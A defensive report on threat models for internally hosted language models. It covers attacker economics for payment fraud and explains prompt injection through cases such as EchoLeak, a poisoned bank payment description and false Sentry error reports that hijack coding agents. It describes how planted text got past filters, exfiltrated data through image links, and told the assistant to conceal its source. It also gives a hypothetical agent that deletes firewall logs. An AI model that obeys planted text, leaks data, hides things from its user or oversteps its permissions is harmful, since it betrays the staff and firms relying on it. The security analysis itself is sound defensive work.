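# Threat models for internally hosted language models: prompt injection, data poisoning and attacker economics

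## What an internally hosted language model is and where an attacker can reach it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works out which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Most people use these models through services such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the company that built the model also runs it. An internal model is one that an organisation runs for its own staff, on its own servers or in a private cloud it controls. Organisations usually then connect the model to their documents, mail and business systems, and most of the security problems start with those connections.

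### The parts

In *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI uses "model" only for the neural network and its parameters, and "AI system" for the model and everything around it. The parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers set during training and stored in ordinary files. A server with graphics processors (GPUs) loads those files and answers requests. Staff reach the server through an application, which shows the chat window, checks who has logged in, and assembles the text sent to the model each time.

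Answering a question doesn't change the model's weights, so the application has to supply whatever the model needs for the task in its input, as one long piece of text. That text holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, any documents the application has fetched, and the user's question. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many of these systems' weaknesses to this design, because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. If a fetched document contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out.

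Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads.

Much of that content comes from a document store. Retrieval means fetching passages from the store and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The store is often a vector database. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the question the same way and fetches the passages whose lists are closest. Connectors are programs that pull in material from mail, file shares and ticket systems, often using their own accounts.

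Tools let the model act. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to use, and the application makes the call with the permissions of the tool's account. What the model is allowed to do therefore depends on the permissions those accounts hold.

The last component is the logs, which are easy to forget. They record questions, answers and tool calls, and after a year they may hold draft contracts, complaints about colleagues and a few passwords that users pasted in. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, lists outputs and logs alongside the weights as data to encrypt.

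### Four set-ups

How much of this an attacker can use depends on which parts a firm has switched on. NIST sorts attackers by what they control: the queries, the resources a model reads, the training data, or the model itself. The common set-ups expose the first three roughly in that order. In any set-up, whoever supplies the weights or can alter them can control the model.

In the simplest case, staff type prompts and the model answers without access to documents or tools. To attack through the prompt, an attacker must be a user or get a user to paste in hostile text. The attacker has little to gain, but the model may reveal its system prompt. For that reason, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to treat prompts as configuration that others can recover and to keep secrets out of them.

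When a chat system uses retrieval, anyone who can write to an indexed document can reach the model. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants or alters documents so that the model retrieves them and gives the answers the attacker wants. Retrieval can also leak data without an attacker. If the document store doesn't apply the permissions on the original files, an innocent question about pay may return a page from the personnel folder. ANSSI notes that firms can enforce access rights in the store, but only as far as the storage software allows.

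An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending mail, changing records or running code. The result of each action goes back into the model's input and shapes the next one, so a hostile passage near the start can steer everything after it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The example is hypothetical, but accounts with too much access that nobody reviews after the first day are common even without AI.

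In the fourth set-up, the firm fine-tunes the model itself by continuing the training on its own examples, which changes the weights. An attacker can change the model's behaviour through training poisoning, which means planting examples in the data used for training or fine-tuning. The change may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. The attacker can also try slow poisoning, which spreads the planted examples over weeks or months in batches small enough that none stands out.

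Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that "poisoning" alone is too vague a term, because an attacker may poison training data, a document store, a tool description or a model's saved memory. The distinction affects how a firm recovers. A firm that finds a planted document can delete it and rebuild the index the same day, but a planted training example has already altered the weights, so the firm has to restore an earlier copy of the model or train it again.

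Fine-tuning also removes access rights from the training data. ANSSI says that nobody can manage user permissions on data once a neural network has been trained on it, and advises firms to assume that anyone who can query the model could extract that data.

### What hosting it internally changes

Hosting a language model internally keeps the questions, documents and answers from outside AI providers. This protection is somewhat weaker in a private cloud, because another company still owns the machines. Internal hosting also removes anonymous users. Unlike a public chatbot, which anyone can query and some people try to break for fun, an internal model takes queries only from people with a staff login, so direct prompt injection must come from an insider or someone using a stolen account.

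Neither gain protects the model against text from outside. A supplier's invoice, a customer's ticket or a web page reaches the model wherever the server is. NIST stresses that a third party mounts an indirect injection, and that the victim is often the legitimate user. A firewall does not keep such text out, because it blocks connections but lets through the mail the firm wants to receive.

A company that hosts its own model also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. It has to patch the server software and the application, follow the GPU maker's security notices, and check the weights after downloading them. The NSA and its partners recommend using checksums, which are short values computed from a file that reveal any alteration. They also recommend inspecting an imported model in a separate, secure zone before running it in the company's normal environment. ANSSI warns that some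 file formats can execute code when software loads them, and recommends safetensors, which keeps the weights separate from anything executable.

A matching checksum proves that the file is the one the publisher released. It does not show what the model learned, and a firm usually knows little about that. The leading closed models cannot be downloaded, so an internal model is often an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. It classes the big families that firms are likely to consider, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, as open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data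 recipe.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a benchmark index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, which is the relevant figure for a firm whose rules exclude Chinese models.

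Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months based on the length of task a model can complete. All three compare the best models of each kind, so a firm will be further behind if it picks a smaller model to save on hardware or keeps the same model for two years. Raschka also points out that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier in private.

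An internal model that lags by three to six months is still good enough to handle mail, tickets and code, which makes it worth attacking. These indices do not measure how readily an open-weight model follows planted instructions.

### The threat model and the attackers

A threat model is a written account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, how much effort an attack would take, and what the attacker would gain. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to require one from the developer of the AI system. This works when the organisation has a contract with the developer, but a firm that has downloaded free weights will usually have to write its own.

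A threat model should cover what needs protecting, who would attack it, by which route, and what the attack would cost and bring in. The things to protect are documents and mail, the money an agent can move, the correctness of the answers staff rely on, and the service itself. The model's weights matter less than official guidance tends to suggest, at least while they are an unmodified public download that a thief could get for free. After fine-tuning on company data, they are as sensitive as the data. The attacker's costs and returns matter because a thief who can get the same money with a phone call has little reason to learn prompt injection, but they tend to be left out. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's table of attackers, for instance, covers access, typical attacks and defences, but not price or profit.

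For an ordinary firm, the main attackers are probably criminals after money. They may want a payment, data to hold to ransom, or passwords to sell. Some only want to use the hardware. The security company Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a collection of 36 research cases and real incidents, includes opportunists who run up usage on other people's models.

Spies want documents and lasting access, and they can wait to get them. Intrinsec gives the example of a North Korean state group that in June 2026 slipped malicious code into more than 80 packages of Mastra, a toolkit for building AI applications, to steal developers' credentials. The group attacked the software supply chain, as it might have done with any popular toolkit, and did not use prompt injection.

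There is less evidence about competitors than about any other group of attackers. Google reported that private companies and researchers were often behind attempts to copy its Gemini models through mass querying, but a competitor can't query a model that requires a staff login. A competitor is more likely to plant text that biases the model's answers. According to Intrinsec, Microsoft found 31 companies hiding prompts in web links so that AI assistants would later recommend them. A bidder could try the same in a tender document.

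Insiders already have a login, know where the valuable documents are, and can edit the wiki. They can also use an agent to do things their own permissions don't allow. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an employee outside the IT department asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it deletes the logs.

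Any of the outsiders above could later gain access to a staff account by stealing a password or session. They could then use an internal model with retrieval to find and summarise in minutes what would otherwise take days of opening folders. Intrinsec cautions that attacks through the language model itself are still rarely attributed with confidence, and that much of the harm to companies comes from ordinary intrusion combined with AI features that have too much access. This list of attackers is therefore more reliable on their motives than on who has actually been injecting prompts.

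### An example: a manufacturer with 2,000 staff

Threat models are easier to judge with a concrete example. A fictional manufacturer with 2,000 staff runs an open-weight model on its own servers. It uses the model for three purposes and fine-tunes it each quarter on resolved support tickets.

| Use | What the model reads | Who can write that text | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chat over the wiki and file shares | Passages that match the question | Staff, and any outsider whose file someone has saved to a share | Answer in text |
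| (b) Assistant for incoming mail and invoices | Messages and attachments | Anyone who knows an address at the firm | Summarise, and pull out invoice details for staff |
| (c) Agent for support tickets and code | Tickets, source code, tool results | Customers, staff, and authors of outside software | Reply, change records, edit and run code |
| Quarterly fine-tuning | Resolved tickets | Customers and support staff | Nothing directly, but it changes the weights behind (a), (b) and (c) |

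A quick review would miss the last row. A customer's ticket from January can become training data for the model used in April, and the same weights then serve the assistant that reads invoices. The tickets also contain customers' details, which staff in every department may now be able to extract through chat. ANSSI recommends training only on data that all the model's users may legitimately see. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude the agent's work with source code and customer records.

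## What it costs and pays to deceive staff for money

A criminal who wants money from the fictional manufacturer does not need to attack its language model. The accounts department pays suppliers every week, so a convincing request may be enough. Payment fraud means deceiving staff into sending money to the attacker, often by posing as a manager or supplier. Police and insurers call it business email compromise (BEC) when the attacker uses email. The costs and returns of payment fraud are the benchmark for any attack on the model.

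### How a payment fraud works

The attacker starts by looking for a firm that owes somebody a large sum. Company websites, tender notices and staff profiles often show who approves payments and which contractors the firm has hired. Much of this research is wasted because an outsider can't see which invoices are due.

Next the attacker needs an identity. The cheap option is a lookalike address with one letter changed, which a mail filter or an alert reader may catch. Taking over a real mailbox costs more, but it shows the attacker genuine invoices, due dates and the way people write to each other. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), an analysis of US cyber insurance claims from 2019 to 2025, describes attackers who use a stolen email chain to pose as a supplier and persuade the victim to change the bank account on an invoice. The mail carries no malware or malicious link, so a filter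 has little to detect. The definition of BEC in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also covers hijacked phone numbers and virtual meetings.

Attackers usually make a mundane request. They pose as a manager who needs an urgent transfer, or as a supplier with new bank details for an invoice the firm really owes. Staff have more trouble spotting the fake supplier, because they expect the invoice and the amount is right. *The Email That Can Cost Your Business Millions* (Nicolo, 2026) attributes these frauds to trusted relationships, routine transactions and gaps in internal controls. An attacker who redirects an invoice can't steal more at once than the invoice is worth, and the attempt fails if somebody phones the real supplier to check.

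Bank transfers make up 86% of the payments that victims of business email compromise (BEC) reported to the FBI. The attacker has to move the money on before a bank freezes it, usually through accounts that belong to other people, some of whom don't know they are part of a fraud. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri received wire instructions, apparently from a title company, for more than $1.3 million. The owner of the receiving account was the victim of a different scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the banks freeze the account. A month later a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because the receiving bank already knew about the account, the sending bank could recall the wire, so reusing the account cost the attackers that $6 million.

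### What victims lose and what attackers keep

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports of online crime from the public, mostly from Americans. In 2025, business email compromise (BEC) caused the second-largest reported losses of any crime type, behind investment fraud.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
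| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

The mean loss per case has fallen two years in a row while the total has risen, so the growth in 2025 came from more cases rather than bigger ones. However, a few huge losses pull the mean above the typical loss. Verizon found a median direct loss of about $50,000 in its BEC claims, with an occasional loss of $10 million.

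Outliers explain only part of the gap between $50,000 and $123,000, because the two sources also count different victims. The FBI's figure includes private individuals, such as home buyers. Verizon's covers only insured organisations and leaves out claims on which the insurer paid nothing, typically because the loss was smaller than the deductible. Leaving out small losses raises the median, so the typical theft may well be below $50,000.

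Many victims never report their losses. For scams in general, Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares $15.9 billion of reported losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. That ratio can't be applied to firms, because they have auditors and insurers and so have more reason to report a theft than an embarrassed individual does. The true total for payment fraud is certainly higher than $3 billion. Nobody knows whether the true mean loss is higher or lower than the reported mean, because firms may stay silent both about small thefts that aren't worth the paperwork and about large ones that would frighten customers.

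Attackers receive only part of what victims lose, because losses also include the cost of investigators, lawyers and lost working time. In 2024, the money that reached attackers made up only 34% of the losses in Verizon's BEC claims. The FBI also works with banks to freeze stolen money through a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. In 2025, it used this process to freeze $679 million of $1.164 billion in attempted thefts, or 58%. The share was 61% for transfers inside the US, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, which implies about 52% for transfers abroad.

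The 58% covers only the cases in which the FBI started the process, so it probably overstates the overall risk to attackers. The FBI started it 3,900 times across all types of fraud, while it received 24,768 complaints about BEC alone. Even if every case had involved BEC, the process would have reached fewer than one in six of those complaints. If all the frozen money had come from BEC victims, it would have covered 22% of their losses. Victims probably never recover most of the money that leaves their accounts, although the attacker still has to pay whoever launders it.

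### The profit formula

An attacker's profit from a campaign can be written as

profit = n(p·m·V − c) − F

where n is the number of targets, p the chance that a target pays, V the sum obtained from one who does, m the share of that sum the attacker keeps after freezes and laundering fees, c the cost of working on one target, and F the fixed cost of the campaign, such as setting up domains and bank accounts.

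To find the break-even point, ignore F and set the profit to zero. Then p·m·V = c, and so

p = c/(mV).

Suppose an attacker spends $200 on each target and loses half of what victims send to freezes and fees. Both figures are guesses. With V at Verizon's median of $50,000, the break-even success rate is 200/(0.5 × 50,000), or 0.8%, which is one success in 125 attempts. If the campaign has 100 targets and a fixed cost of $5,000, that adds $50 per target and raises the break-even rate to 1%. Two successes in the 100 attempts would bring in $50,000 after losses, against costs of $25,000, for a profit of $25,000.

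Using the FBI's mean of $123,000 instead of the median, the attacker needs about one success in 300 attempts to break even, before fixed costs. A gang that makes thousands of attempts can reasonably plan on the mean, because its rare big wins pay for the failures. But an attacker who tries ten firms, with a 2% chance of success at each, has an 82% chance of earning nothing.

In this formula, p is the chance that a message leads to a payment. If half the messages reach the right person, one reader in five believes them, and one believed request in ten gets past the firm's payment checks, then p is 1%. Phishing studies usually measure a much earlier step, such as a click.

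### Ransomware and break-ins

Ransomware is the obvious alternative for a criminal who wants money. The attacker breaks in, encrypts or steals the firm's files, and demands payment. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, tracked about $820 million in such payments in 2025 and expects the figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more of them. That is less than a third of the BEC losses reported to the FBI, even though Chainalysis isn't limited to victims who report to an American agency. The FBI's own ransomware figure is only $32 million, which it says is artificially low because some victims report no amount and the total leaves out lost business.

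Fewer ransomware victims now pay. Chainalysis puts the share that paid in 2025 at 28%, according to The Record, or 29%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, which gives 63% for 2024. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches, found that 31% paid. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* gives 48%, but only for victims whose data the attackers encrypted.

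The estimates of a typical ransom are even further apart. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* reports that Chainalysis's median rose from about $12,700 to nearly $60,000 in a year. Verizon's median is $139,875, and Sophos's is $769,000. These figures can't all describe the same population of victims. Chainalysis counts any payment it can trace on a blockchain, including small ones from small victims, while a security vendor like Sophos hears more from larger organisations. Anyone using a ransom in the profit formula should try more than one of these values.

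Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access cheaply. SANS, a security training organisation, cites an average asking price of about $671 in 2025. If 28% of victims pay a ransom, at $60,000 each, a buyer recovers the price of access when one purchase in 25 leads to a ransom demand. The real break-even rate must be much higher, because the attacker still has to spread through the network, get around the backups and negotiate. Payment fraud requires none of that work, and the victim makes the transfer without knowing it is a crime.

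Verizon's breach data show a human element in 62% of breaches overall and 56% at manufacturers. These figures count a person's part at any stage, so they don't support security vendors' common claim that most breaches begin with people. Phishing was the way in for 16% of breaches, and pretexting, which means winning someone's trust with an invented story, for 6%. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches overall and 38% at manufacturers, and by abusing stolen credentials in 13% overall. None of these percentages measures payment fraud, because Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data, and a clerk who pays a false invoice may not disclose any.

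### Why many possible attacks hardly ever happen

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley ask why most people online come to no harm in a given year, even though nearly everyone does something insecure. If attackers always found the weakest link, the damage would be enormous.

They argue that the weakest-link picture only fits an attacker set on one victim. An attacker who targets many people has to pay for every attempt, including the failures, and so cares about the average return. In their example, knowing the name of someone's dog would occasionally open a bank account because some people use it as their password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

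In the formula, p is an average over everyone the attacker spends money on. An attack that costs $200 per firm to try and succeeds at one firm in 2,000 breaks even only if each success leaves the attacker with $400,000. Such an attack can work in a laboratory and still be almost absent from police statistics. This is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the absence of a crime wave, which may only mean that criminals have found something cheaper to do.

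The argument doesn't apply to a salaried spy who wants one company's drawings. It is also weaker where attackers can tell in advance which targets are vulnerable, for example by scanning the internet for unpatched servers. Payment fraud gets around the problem because, although each attempt takes some research, every firm has invoices, the same story works on most firms, and one success can cover the cost of a hundred failures.

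The argument's biggest weakness today is that it depends on prices, and research has become much cheaper. In 2011, someone had to read a million people's posts to find their dogs' names. A language model can now do much of that reading for very little money.

### What AI has changed

Controlled studies have mostly tested whether models can write phishing emails that get people to click a link. The best-known is by Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024), who built a tool that searched the web for information about each person and then wrote a tailored email. They divided 101 participants into four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails the AI tool wrote without human help, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. The tool collected accurate and useful information in 88% of cases.

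With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from the mid-30s to the mid-70s, so the study can't show whether the model or the experts wrote better phishing emails. The difference between 54% and 12% is too large to attribute to chance. More important for an attacker, Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

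A later test had a much lower click rate. In 2025, Reuters journalists worked with Heiding to send 108 older volunteers phishing emails written by commercial chatbots, and about 11% clicked. The emails weren't tailored to each person, which may explain part of the gap. If so, researching each target matters more than polished prose. The test also had no human-written emails for comparison. The models in both experiments are long out of date, so neither result is an upper limit on what attackers can do now.

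AI appears much less often in crime reports. Only 135 of the BEC complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned it, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of all BEC losses. The true share is surely higher, because the FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI, and someone who receives a well-written email can't tell that a model wrote it. These data can't show how much higher. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had researched or used AI assistance in 15 documented techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware examples involved uncommon methods. So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks cheaper more than it has produced new ones.

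The formula can be used to roughly estimate how this affects payment fraud. The table keeps the earlier assumptions (V = $50,000, m = 0.5 and F = $5,000) but assumes that a model cuts the cost per target from $200 to $5.

| Cost per target | Number of targets | Break-even chance, including F |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100 | 1% (1 in 100) |
| $5 | 100 | 0.22% (about 1 in 450) |
| $5 | 10,000 | 0.022% (about 1 in 4,500) |

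Cheap research helps most when the attacker also targets far more firms, because with only 100 targets the fixed cost dominates. The attacker still needs bank accounts that will accept $50,000 from a stranger, which a model doesn't provide, and a campaign with many more successes needs many more of them. The need for these accounts probably limits the growth of payment fraud more than writing the messages ever did.

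Attackers also use AI to fake voices and faces. The standard example is from early 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing until a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues convinced them the request was real. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

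A finance director in Singapore fell for a similar call in March 2025 and sent about $499,000. The director became suspicious when the attackers asked for another $1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment. Such cases make the news because they are unusual. A phone call takes less effort than a staged meeting and may work well enough. Verizon found that simulated attacks by voice and text message had a median success rate 40% higher than those by email, although it had data from only 35 such campaigns.

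### Controls that stop the payment

Firms usually respond by training staff to spot fakes, but this achieves little. In a randomised experiment by Grant Ho and colleagues (2025), more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Training lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points. The Arup employee was suspicious from the start and was still deceived. Payment rules that work even when an employee has been deceived protect a firm better than training does.

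The most useful rule is to check any change of bank details or unusual transfer request by phoning the supplier or manager on a number the firm already had on file. The FBI advises against making any payment change without checking it with the intended recipient. Phoning a known number also works against cloned voices, because a criminal who can imitate the supplier's bookkeeper still doesn't answer the supplier's phone. The rule fails if the clerk dials the number printed on the false invoice. It can also fail if the attacker has taken over the real number, but that seems rare, as the FBI received only 971 complaints in 2025 about criminals moving a victim's phone service to their own device.

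Two people should have to approve large payments, but this helps only if the second approver checks the request independently. Suppose each person misses one false request in five. If they check separately, both will miss it one time in 25, but if the second trusts the first, the rate stays at one in five. A second approver adds little protection when both people rely on the same forged email or fake video call.

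Delaying payments after a supplier's bank details change is a cheap defence that deserves more attention. The firm accepts the new account but sends no money to it for a few working days, and meanwhile notifies the supplier through the old contact details so that the real supplier has time to object. Some genuine suppliers will be paid late and complain. The rule should have no exception for urgent cases, because attackers will always claim that their request is urgent.

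If a firm has already sent the money, it should ask its bank at once to recall the payment, and it should report the full transaction details to the police. In one case from August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudulent account, and all of it was still there when the FBI contacted the receiving bank.

These rules can turn the attacker's profit into a loss. The earlier example had 100 targets, a 2% chance of success and $25,000 of profit. If every target called back and caught nine in ten false requests, the chance would drop to 0.2% and the attacker could expect to lose $20,000. Calling back makes a firm's own money safer, but one firm can't cause that loss alone, because the attacker's return depends on the average across all targets and an outsider can't see who calls back.

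The rules work the same whether a person or a model accepted the false invoice. At the manufacturer, a false invoice may deceive the assistant for incoming mail as easily as a clerk, and more easily if the mail also contains a prompt injection. Changing the account number still requires a phone call, a second approver and a delay. For these checks to work, the clerk must take the phone number from the supplier record and not from the assistant's summary, the model's output must not count as one of the two approvals, and no agent should be able to change a supplier's bank details on its own.

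## Tracing how prompt injection could reach an internal model and do harm

A false invoice can deceive the manufacturer's mail assistant with just a wrong account number. With prompt injection, the attacker also adds text meant for the model, such as an instruction to search the mailbox or to leave a warning out of the summary. This works because of how language models read their input. Whether the injection does harm depends on what the firm has connected to the model.

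### Why a model follows text it should only read

Instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text. Developers can mark a passage as a document, and training can make a model favour the developer's instructions, but neither creates a boundary that the software enforces.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "prompt injection" to September 2022, when the developer Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection. In the early cases, the attacker was the user, who typed commands to override the developer's instructions. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party could also be the attacker. They planted instructions on web pages, and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them when it read those pages for an ordinary user.

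NIST draws the same analogy. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. Web developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. This works because databases handle commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of one, so it has no separate channels for instructions and data.

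David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. Filtering for known phrases won't solve this, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

For this reason, he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. This is a judgement about current models, and a future design might separate instructions from data. Until then, he suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. He says that if a firm limits the model's rights and still can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

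Brodt and colleagues add that SQL injection gives the same result every time and mostly stays inside the database, whereas prompt injection is unpredictable and can reach anything the application can access. An attack that fails once may work later, so a firm learns little from a single test in which its model refuses.

### The chain of conditions

A model that follows planted text hasn't yet hurt anyone. For harm to result, five conditions have to hold:

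1. The attacker can place text somewhere.
2. The model reads that text.
3. The model follows it.
4. The model can reach something valuable, such as private documents or a tool that changes records.
5. The result can leave the firm, or somebody or something inside acts on it.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a shorter list of conditions for data theft: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The longer chain also covers attacks that don't need outside communication. An agent can do damage inside the firm by deleting records, and an employee who believes a false answer may carry out the harmful action themselves.

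Every link is necessary, so breaking any one of them stops the attack. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance that a link holds, given that the earlier ones did. Suppose an attacker can always send a message, the model reads it half the time and follows it one time in five, and the last two links are open. The attack then succeeds 10% of the time. A filter that makes the model follow only one such message in fifty cuts this to 1%, but an attacker who sends a hundred messages still has a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. If the firm removes the only way out, the chance is zero however many messages arrive. (All of these numbers are invented.)

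The difficulty is in knowing that a link is really broken, because a system may have more ways out than its owner thinks.

### EchoLeak, link by link

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

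Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send email to the mailboxes it searched. The attacker placed the text in an ordinary email, which had no attachment and didn't need to come from a trusted sender.

Copilot then had to read the email, which happened only if an employee asked a question that retrieved it. Because retrieval fetches passages rather than whole messages, the researchers wrote one long email covering many routine office subjects, so that many different questions would each match some passage. People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything, though the victim does have to use Copilot (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

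Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. It missed this email because the text read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, then followed the instructions in the email.

The attack targeted whatever Copilot had in its input at that moment, including the earlier conversation and any files it had fetched. Copilot could fetch anything the employee was allowed to open. In the planted text, the attacker told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive part of this material.

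Getting the data out was harder, because Copilot couldn't send mail. The researchers had it place the data inside the web address of an image. A browser showing the answer requests the image from that address, and whoever runs the server there can read the request. Microsoft filtered outside links out of Copilot's answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The page also allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker. The planted text also told Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

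The attack would have failed if the classifier had caught the email or the filter had removed every outside link. A stricter list of approved sites would have helped less, because the attacker could still have tried to get the employee to click a link.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Nobody has reported a victim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Because scores for the same flaw can differ this much, a firm shouldn't rank its repairs by severity score alone.

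EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration against a real product, though Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was new because the victim didn't have to click, but data theft by prompt injection had been shown before. Brodt and colleagues list demonstrations from August 2024 against Slack's AI assistant and against Copilot itself, and Willison (2025) had already seen the basic pattern in a dozen products. Even after EchoLeak was fixed, a further attack in August 2026 made Copilot leak a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

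The main difference with a self-hosted system is that the firm controls how data can leave. Ravia writes that no setting available to Copilot's customers could have prevented the attack. A firm that runs its own chat page can refuse to show outside images or links. But it also has to find and fix such a flaw itself, whereas Microsoft fixed Copilot for every customer at once.

Where a firm can detect or block the leak also depends on which machine sends the data. In EchoLeak, the request started in the employee's browser, so a firewall rule on the model's server would not have stopped it. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the request came from the provider's side. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the victim's browser and company monitoring might therefore show nothing. A self-hosted agent would send that request from the firm's own server, where the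 firm can log and block it.

Intrinsec also describes the image trick in Google's Gemini Enterprise, where a shared document or calendar invitation could carry the injected text, and in Grafana, which companies use for monitoring dashboards. Anyone building an internal chat page should assume attackers know about the trick.

### Outside text in systems that look internal

The next three cases involve fields and files that staff tend to think of as their own, unlike email, which they know comes from outside. All three were researchers' tests, not criminal incidents, although one ran on the systems of real companies that had not arranged the test.

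*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test with bunq, a European digital bank. The researchers sent €0.02 to a customer account and put instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked for recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the payment and showed a false request to log in again, inside the bank's own app. The bank's filter caught a crude version of the instructions but missed one that resembled ordinary payment text. bunq has since fixed the flaw, and the researchers checked the fix.

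The assistant didn't need to send data anywhere, because the attack's last step would have been the customer believing the message. A finance department faces a similar risk if it lets an internal model read bank statements, since anyone can add text to a statement's description field by sending the firm two cents. Self-hosting doesn't remove this risk, but the firm can leave the description field out of the model's input when the task doesn't need it.

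An attacker can reach a coding agent through a false error report. Many software firms use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from their applications. The key for sending reports is visible in a website's code, so anyone can send one. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how the company Tenet Security sent false reports containing a command presented as a fix. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with open errors, the agent ran the command with the developer's permissions. The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with an 85% success rate in controlled tests. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent it.

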